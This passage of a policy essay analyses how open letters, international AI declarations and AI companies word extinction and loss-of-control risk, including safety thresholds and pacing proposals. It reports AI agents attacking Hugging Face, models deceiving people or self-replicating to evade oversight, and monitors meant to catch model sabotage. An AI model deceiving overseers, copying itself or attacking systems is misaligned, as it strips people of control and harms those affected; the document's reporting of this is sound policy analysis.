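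The superintelligence statement mentions extinction only in its introduction, as the last item in a list that starts with economic obsolescence and includes lost freedoms and national security. Its demand doesn't mention any harm. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said he signed because people don't want AI that grooms children and serves ads. Like Weld with the Asilomar principles, he may have signed without fearing extinction.

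The Red Lines organisers went further and left the word out. They considered including it but judged that most of the heads of state and organisations would then refuse to sign. They wrote instead about the loss of meaningful human control, which they thought more concrete for policymakers and which would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction.

This is the most direct testimony from any drafter that naming extinction loses signatories. The organisers had some early feedback from signatories, but they didn't circulate two versions and compare the responses. One of their best-known supporters, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, signed the superintelligence statement a month later even though its introduction mentions extinction. Hinton and Bengio had also signed the CAIS statement, as had two others listed among the Red Lines supporters in *Global Call for AI Red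 Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* (Charbel Raphaël, 2025). The word "extinction" might have put off many politicians, but it wouldn't have put off everyone.

The Red Lines organisers also declined to endorse any particular red line. They offer examples, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. The signatories therefore agree on a deadline and the need for enforcement, but not on what governments should enforce.

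### A request to prepare

Pacing the Frontier asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes the letter's wide support to three choices: asking for preparation rather than action, writing "pace" where earlier campaigners wrote "pause", and not spelling out the threat to human existence.

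The wording attracted signatories who want different things. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

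Unlike the 2023 pause letter, this request won support from companies. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and the company endorsed it, while OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI. Meta declined to comment. The Hugging Face attack may have contributed as much to this support as the request's wording. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

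Most employees did not sign. By one count that thezvi quotes, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior scientists were much more likely to have signed than these averages suggest. A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories. Of these, 267 are anonymous, so even this mild request may have felt risky to some. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Willison.

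News reports can easily lose such careful wording. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, told CNN's readers that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, kept the caveat that a slowdown might never become necessary. A lawmaker who read only CNN's version would have thought that over a thousand employees wanted the government to slow AI development, though many of them had avoided asking for that.

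### What could a regulator observe?

Naming extinction gives a government a reason to act and a sense of how much might be at stake. But a regulator would have to watch for something that comes earlier, because no inspector can observe extinction in time to prevent it.

The 2025 statement defines superintelligence by its level of ability, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Testers could in principle check whether a system meets that description, but a system that passed would already exist, and the signatories want to stop anyone from developing it. A regulator would need an earlier warning sign, such as a score on narrower tests or the amount of computing power used in training.

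The pause letter came closest to offering such a sign. When critics pointed out that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that computing power was a good proxy and that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it gave no number. Still, a regulator can count chips and hours of use without judging how intelligent the resulting system is.

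Self-improvement happens inside a company, so an inspector with access to the company's records could find out how much of the research code AI wrote, which experiments AI chose, and whether a person approved each training run. El Cronista's *UN* reported that Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher, told a conference held by AI Safety Connect at the UN that as AI takes over more of the process, it becomes very hard to ensure that the new system has the intended goal. But the change is gradual, so someone has to decide how much automation is too much. Outsiders also can't see the automation without the company's cooperation, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show.

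The Future of Life Institute has become stricter on self-improving AI. The Asilomar principles allowed developers to build self-improving systems under strict controls. By March 2026, the Pro-Human declaration held that nobody should design AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve". That September, in *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's policy director called for immediate limits on self-improvement (Brakel, 2026).

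METR estimated Anthropic's pace of progress from the growth of its benchmark scores, but a regulator would also need to know what pace is acceptable. A limit on overall speed could miss the danger, because fast progress in translation might be harmless while even slow progress in designing pathogens would be harmful.

Politicians have nonetheless adopted the language of pace. In a 4 September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lawmakers who led three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated initiatives to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei used the phrase in the title of an essay that month. The lawmakers' wording suggests that they knew of the employees' statement, which is better evidence of influence than timing alone. However, they were also reacting to AI models "going rogue". Their letter asked companies to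 act, so it is a public endorsement and not yet a rule.

### Objections and replies

Some critics of the pause letter called it hype, since warnings about superhuman machines can make today's products sound more impressive than they are. The organisers replied that AI already competed with people at many tasks and that they knew of no natural law preventing it from going further, though they conceded that they might be wrong. Responding to the same objection in 2025, Tegmark agreed that companies overhype a great deal but pointed out that AI had advanced faster than most people predicted. Pacing the Frontier is open to a similar charge, because employees who say their companies may be close to automating AI research are also advertising those companies. However, they are also asking for tools that could hold their employers back.

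Others asked whether the pause letter neglected present harms. The organisers denied it and listed discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs among their concerns. They also noted that they had supported the EU's AI Act. The letter warns about propaganda and automation, and it cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper by critics of large language models, in the same note as Bostrom's book on superintelligence. But the pause, its only remedy with a deadline, applied to models that didn't exist yet.

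The Pro-Human declaration addresses this objection by covering both present and future harms. Its supporters include unions, faith groups, conservative media figures and progressive organisations, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The declaration doesn't contain the word "extinction", but its principle that AI must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future" describes an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. Its breadth makes a signature harder to interpret, because signatories agree only with what the Future of Life Institute calls "the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, published a supplement that affirms the declaration's five headings and adds eight policies on work, but doesn't repeat its call to prohibit superintelligence.

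Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi quotes at length, criticized Pacing the Frontier for not being alarming enough. He argued that "emerging risks" could mean either AI agents that hack companies today or future machines that wipe out humanity, and that readers would think of the hacking even though many signatories meant the machines. He compared the statement's hopeful opening to engineers praising the commutes a bridge will allow when they disagree about whether it will collapse. thezvi thinks the ambiguity is deliberate and justified, because a more explicit text would have had fewer important signatories. Nobody tested that by offering employees a version that named extinction.

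Several organisers have also had to explain how anyone would check compliance. The Red Lines organisers propose a treaty, national regulators who license advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles. But chemical weapons inspectors know which substances to look for, and the Red Lines campaign has not yet decided what AI inspectors would look for.

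In the September 2026 statement on recursive self-improvement, signatories object that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to agree on a common threshold, with an authority that can enforce it and auditors who decide what to test and can publish what they find. They also welcome a recent declaration by a group of governments calling for human control of AI, which The Straits Times covered in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

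This more specific demand had 31 signatories after four days, while the Red Lines call launched with more than 200 prominent signatories. This gap fits the trade-off, but the Red Lines organisers may have spent longer collecting names before launch.

The statement does not specify where the threshold should be. Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy, so companies could automate nearly all of their research without crossing the threshold, whereas every leading company has already crossed it under the broader usage.

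## How do governments word the risk in international declarations?

Like the organisers of open letters, governments negotiating a declaration can lose signatories if they use blunter wording. Between October 2023 and February 2026, governments agreed on six prominent texts about AI. All six are non-binding, and none mentions extinction or existential risk.

### From "self-replicating" models to "security aspects"

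The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, released a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023 (Crouse, 2023, *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*). The code, titled *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, lists risks that developers should look for, including models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". Training other models is one part of recursive self-improvement, so the G7 governments had put that subject into an official text almost three years before the campaigners' statement of September 2026.

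The G7 code doesn't explain why self-replication would be dangerous. The largest harm it describes is a chain reaction that damages, at most, one city, one community or one field of activity, which falls far short of human extinction. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self replication risk* reads too much into the wording when it calls it a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may be an existential risk. A program that copies itself could also be a computer worm that does expensive damage, and a government can want developers to test for that without expecting extinction.

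In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic way of describing loss of control over AI.

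On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, without a vote. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other countries backed the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (UN General Assembly, 2024) covers only non-military AI and describes the risks mainly as obstacles to the UN's development goals, along with discrimination, invasions of privacy and accidents. Its firmest passage calls on countries to "refrain from or cease the use of" systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights, whereas the Bletchley signatories didn't ask anyone to stop using any system.

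Introducing the resolution, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that AI "poses existential, universal challenges" (SC Media, *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*). Her next sentence was about deepfakes and political debate, not human extinction.

South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024. The Korea Times (2024) noted that the Seoul meetings added innovation and inclusion to Bletchley's focus on safety. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that treats the three goals as interrelated. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which has the most specific account of danger in the six texts. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces both documents. In the longer one, the ministers recognise "severe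 risks" from models that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, and from models with a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or replicating without permission.

China, Brazil and Ireland signed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Seoul ministers' list, which adds Mexico and New Zealand. The Seoul texts don't explain the absences.

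The ministers also planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The statement from that summit, held in February 2025, doesn't mention thresholds (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). It commends the earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but its only explicit reference to risk is a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". Access to AI comes first among its priorities.

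The published list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, though Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* later counted 61 countries. The United States and Britain did not sign, as The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025). A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Milder wording on risk didn't win over either country, and Britain's complaint was partly that the text had too little about danger.

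The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk" or "safety" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Its nearest equivalent is a remark that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The Bletchley signatories had affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The resemblance suggests that somebody started from the Bletchley sentence and softened it.

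The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the first total of 88 endorsers. With late signatures, the ministry's list now has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States, Britain, China and Russia, but not Nigeria, South Africa or Thailand, which had signed in Paris. The ministry gives no reason for their absence.

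| Text | Endorsers | Strongest wording on risk | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, October 2023 | 7 countries and the EU | "self-replicating" models | Everyone outside the G7 |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, plus New Zealand later | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Russia |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | Adopted without a vote | "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights" | None |
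| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks", including evading human oversight | China, Brazil, Ireland |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries and two regional bodies | "risks of AI to information integrity" | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | "potential security aspects" | Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand |

### How negotiators settle on a word

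The host country typically circulates a draft declaration and revises it in response to other governments' objections until enough of them will sign. Most of this happens before any leader arrives. All the EU's member states had approved the Paris statement by 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft of the New Delhi text, dated 10 February 2026, that is almost identical to the final version and already refers to "security aspects". The Council labelled this draft "revised", so any argument over the word "risk" took place earlier and in private.

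Contentious words rarely stay in international declarations because every additional signatory is another possible objector. Suppose a host wants 30 governments to sign, and each has a 90 per cent chance of accepting the word "existential". If they decide independently, the chance that all 30 accept it is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. If each government instead has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a word, the chance that all of them accept it is about 74 per cent with 30 governments, but only about 40 per cent with 90. In practice, governments influence one another, and a host can proceed without a few of them, as France did.

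Governments can agree on "catastrophic" more easily than "existential" because they can accept it for different reasons. One minister may be thinking of an engineered pandemic, another of a cyberattack on a power grid, and a third of human extinction. The Bletchley wording makes agreement easier still, because the harm is only "potential" and "even catastrophic" marks the far end of a range. "Existential" would leave out the first two concerns. It would also require governments to take sides in a dispute among experts. Computer Weekly reported that a panel at the Royal Society, a week before the summit, complained that the emphasis on existential risk took attention away from harms that were already happening. A government that formally agreed that AI might end humanity would also have to explain to voters why it still allowed companies to build it.

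This reasoning fits the texts but doesn't prove that anyone proposed the word "existential" and was overruled. Six days before the summit, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted the extinction statement in a speech and promised to "push hard" for an international statement about the nature of the risks. The declaration doesn't go as far as his speech. Other governments may have refused to go further, or Britain may never have asked them to, since Sunak also said he didn't want to be alarmist.

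Declarations with more signatories bring in development and access because most countries don't build the most capable models. A government without a leading AI company can't order one to test its systems, but it can ask for computing power, training and infrastructure in return for its signature. In a speech, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" in which most developing countries are "left out in the cold". In New Delhi, India's technology minister told reporters that everyone had accepted the goal of spreading AI resources more widely. African governments' own AI strategies share this emphasis, and Iluobe and Selvan graded all of them "high" on development.

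Two texts from 2024 give some evidence that larger groups of governments word the risk more mildly. In March, the whole UN membership adopted a resolution about development goals. Two months later, 27 countries described models that deceive people and copy themselves. The milder text came first, so a loss of interest in risk over time doesn't explain the difference.

Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia all signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, so developing countries don't necessarily object to strong wording about risk. The UN resolution also had development in its title from the start. By the time of the Paris and New Delhi summits, the hosts, the American government, the summit themes and the number of countries had all changed. Membership probably accounts for some of the softer wording, but these six texts can't show how much.

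### From the 2023 statement to the first safety institutes

The events of 2023 offer a chance to test whether naming extinction influenced a government. Britain's main steps came in this order:

- 24 May: Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, which all three had signed.
- Early June: Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.
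- 26 October: he quoted the statement in a speech and announced an AI Safety Institute.
- 1–2 November: the summit took place, and the government launched the institute.

Some evidence connects these events by more than their dates. Sunak responded to the statement within days, telling broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports of an existential risk and that "the government is looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). The announcement of the summit, which SheCanCode reprinted as *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a warning that dozens of leading experts had issued the week before. This shows that officials thought the warning helped to justify the summit, though they may already have been planning it and added the reference because it was topical.

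The October speech is better evidence. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, pointed out that many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of these dangers, and concluded that leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He then presented the institute and the summit as two of the ways he was acting. So the person who made the decisions publicly attributed them to the warnings. His account isn't conclusive, because politicians like to give high-minded reasons for their decisions. The effect of a warning also depends on who gives it, and the same sentence signed only by campaigners might have influenced him less.

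Other steps came too early for the statement to have caused them. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) reports that Sunak and the three company heads discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" at their meeting on 24 May. The government had already set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, whose duties included AI safety. The joint statement described Britain as "well placed to lead" international discussions.

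So the prime minister had heard about existential risk at least six days before the statement appeared. One of Sunak's advisers, Matt Clifford, was also worried, and The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported his warning about AI and deadly weapons. The public statement may have persuaded Sunak to do more, or it may have given him a reason to announce what his advisers already wanted. Records from before 30 May of the government's plans for a summit could settle this.

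The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a rival explanation. DIGIT credits it with triggering the surge of interest in AI and intensifying the debate about regulation, which helps to explain why a prime minister was giving speeches about AI in 2023. It explains less well why Britain chose to test models for extreme dangers, since the European Parliament was debating AI in the same months and was preparing to vote on a broad law instead.

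National ambition is a stronger competing explanation. Four days before the extinction statement, Sunak discussed Britain's position as a "science and technology superpower" with Google's chief executive, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). In October he argued that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. Ambition could even explain why Britain chose safety as the subject. Britain couldn't outspend the United States or China on building AI, but Sunak claimed that the leading companies had given it a level of access to their models that no other country had.

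This evidence suggests that the warnings helped make extreme risk the subject of British policy. The existing taskforce and the wish for international influence then did much to shape that policy.

That policy did not include a law. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described how the government had set out a "pro-innovation" approach in March 2023 and still held to it when the statement appeared. In the October speech where he quoted the extinction warning, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Of the five steps of policy uptake, extinction risk received attention and a prime minister's public endorsement, but the official text that followed used a weaker word, and the summit produced no binding rule.

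Britain gained a public institute with staff and a budget. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists its three functions as testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research and sharing information with other countries. The summit also led to an international scientific report on advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement. Sunak had proposed such a report, modelled on the UN's climate panel.

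Other developments followed the extinction statement, but the documents don't link them to it. The United States, Japan and Singapore had launched their own institutes by May 2024, according to the UK government. They may have been copying Britain or responding to the same concerns. The G7 code appeared in the same week as the summit, but the G7 governments had agreed to work together on AI safety before the statement was published.

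### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain's new Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change, although the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child abuse images.

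When Sunak announced the institute, he promised that it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". The government later dropped some of the milder harms but kept the extreme risks, although the new name can look like a retreat from them, especially beside the Paris statement. Those who accept the distraction hypothesis would see these priorities as the wrong way round.

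The institute continued to test whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can copy itself to other computers, which involves steps such as obtaining money and computing power. Models at the time could complete many of the steps but not the whole process. Three months later, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. It was still working on the self-replication that the G7 had listed in 2023 and the loss of control that the Seoul ministers had described, although the Paris statement mentioned neither.

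## How do AI companies describe the risk?

The companies that build the most capable models publish a great deal about what might go wrong with them, and their wording depends on the audience. OpenAI addressed its Charter, which The Next Web (2018) covered on 10 April 2018, to the public and other AI developers. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and warns of a race to build it "without time for adequate safety precautions". On 18 April, OpenAI's Jack Clark (2018) told a US House subcommittee that he would concentrate on ethics, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI, and that success in these areas would keep the United States globally competitive.

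By June 2026, Clark had co-founded Anthropic and co-written *When AI builds itself*, the company's text on recursive self-improvement published that month. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to take the subject to lawmakers within months. The 2018 contrast may therefore partly reflect how remote the danger looked then, as well as the audience.

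OpenAI's Charter doesn't mention extinction, but it makes the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026), the principles OpenAI published in 2026 take the opposite approach to competition and mention AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter.

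### From "existential risk" to "losing control"

OpenAI's leaders used the term "existential risk" most directly in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published eight days before the one-sentence statement on extinction. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority that could inspect and restrict any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It would focus on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. Three years before "pacing" became a slogan, they also suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. But they judged the risks of the systems then on sale to be similar to those of other internet technologies, so the proposal would have restricted little that OpenAI was selling.

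By 2026, company leaders thought the danger was much closer, but they usually described it as a loss of control. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic explains how that might happen, without saying whether anyone would die. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers didn't intend. If models build their successors, these faults could become more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lose control.

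In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that earlier warnings often sounded like "religion or science fiction", though he thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be catastrophic but not yet existential, although he expects the possible damage to keep growing if safeguards don't improve.

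The essay prompted Congressman Ro Khanna to ask Amodei for his "P(doom)", the probability he assigns to disaster, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). In November, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). This is a good objection to giving a single number, but he could still give two, one if his proposed law is adopted and one if it isn't, so that lawmakers could see how much he thinks the law would reduce the risk.

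OpenAI published its own essay on the same day, in which Altman and Brockman wrote that AI far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly with human goals. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports their conclusion that OpenAI would rather give up on superintelligence than let people lose control of what happens to them. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) points out that in June OpenAI had listed "Build an automated AI researcher" as a core goal in the same post that called for an international body able to slow AI development.

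The companies may have avoided the word "extinction" for the same reasons as the Red Lines organisers. They may also not have wanted customers to think about their own deaths.

### Superintelligence as a product

Meta has mostly presented superintelligence as a product. When Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, he told staff in a memo that it would deliver "personal superintelligence for everyone", according to Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence*. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes him defining superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". Microsoft adopted the word in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, who led its AI division, announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence".

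Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's laboratory, wrote in a post on 22 November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the post at length. Wang wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", or of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. He also criticised others in the industry for the "lazy" assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to make it safe.

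Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but noted that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene, according to Common Dreams. The next day, Wang said that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model by months and had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI. He added that Zuckerberg wanted every developer to use the "vast majority" of its computing power to serve customers rather than to pursue recursive self-improvement, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Serving customers also earns money, so this would be an easy promise for a company with billions of users. "Vast majority" could also mean 60 per cent or 99 per cent.

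Google and Microsoft have been less specific. The head of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement in 2023 and later called for internationally agreed safeguards. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" in September 2026. That month, Google's Logan Kilpatrick described "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the company, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

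### How a fear becomes a threshold

Like regulators, developers have to watch for warning signs of a catastrophe, such as a model's ability to design a pathogen or to hide a plan from the people monitoring it. Their safety policies list such abilities and specify the safeguards required once a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

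Altman wrote in September 2026 that these policies had focused on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to the development before release, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the gap, since the agents responsible were being tested. OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that it expects to make a model much more capable.

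Two rules from November 2026 directly address AI development. OpenAI proposed one for the whole industry, and Anthropic has adopted its own as an experiment.

| | OpenAI's proposed standard | Anthropic's waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk | AI so far beyond human understanding that people can't control it | AI that improves its successors faster than people can follow |
| Threshold | A level of perplexity, combined with other evaluations | A new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" |
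| Test | Whether people can still monitor the model | Whether the model is more capable than earlier ones |
| Required response | Show that safeguards are sufficient before going further | Keep the model out of research on more capable AI for 14 days |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. OpenAI considers it the closest thing to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that came next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, a model that gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, because the product is 1/64 and the cube root of 64 is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely words.

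Suppose the industry set its first threshold at a perplexity of 4 on an agreed collection of text, and a developer expected its next model to reach 3.9. Before training that model, the developer would have to show that its staff could still see what its models were doing. It might have to catch a model's sabotage attempts in 99 of 100 trials. If it caught only 60, it would have to improve its monitoring before going ahead.

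Passing would probably become harder at each threshold. Developers now monitor models partly by reading the models' written reasoning. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman expects this to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Perplexity also has a weakness as a measure of danger, because reinforcement learning could make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. The model might then become more dangerous without crossing the threshold, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations too.

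Neither rule requires anyone to agree that AI could end humanity, since a developer who finds the idea absurd could still measure perplexity or count 14 days.

### Is 14 days enough?

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, longer than the 14-day version, and to let a qualified agency extend it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that after six more generations of AI, Anthropic could no longer stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to only 84 days.

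By the same calculation, the proposed law would add more time. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make AI safer. By that standard, the legal minimum might add enough time, but Anthropic's own rule adds far too little. The number of generations is a guess, and a wait delays progress by its full length only if people and older models achieve nothing in the meantime.

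Anthropic said it might lengthen the wait over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times. Häggström's more fundamental objection is that a company should stop if it thinks it may be on course to destroy the world, even if its competitors don't. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

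### Promises and positions on bills

Anthropic once promised something closer to what Häggström wants. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Four months later, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

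A conditional promise is weaker but perhaps easier to keep, since nobody has to fall behind to honour it. But no system yet exists for verifying that rivals have stopped, so Anthropic's promise requires nothing until somebody solves that problem. Anthropic thinks secret training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. In November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its own pledge, Amodei argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

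The companies' positions on legislation also help show whether they mean what they say about risk. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop US states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed this as "far too blunt", according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*. He wanted a federal standard that would make developers publish how they test their models and how they reduce the risks. Anthropic already published such information, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, so his alternative would have required little change from the company.

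His November 2026 proposal would place a heavier burden on Anthropic. It includes compulsory testing and the power to block a model's training or use when its safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the federal rules would remain liable for harm. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further and would ban superintelligence. Casar responded to the proposal, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

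OpenAI warned about the dangers of AI before it supported binding rules. In July 2026, while Altman was saying that AI might have to slow down, the company still opposed direct government regulation of models and preferred checks by independent industry organisations, according to Inc. Russia. On 9 September it called for mandatory oversight (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). A company's language about danger is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a particular bill.

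### Is it marketing?

Many critics think that companies warn of extinction to advertise their products. Their argument has four steps:

1. A company gains if investors and customers believe its technology is extraordinarily powerful.
2. A warning that the technology could end humanity encourages that belief.
3. The company gives the warning for that reason.
4. The public should therefore discount it.

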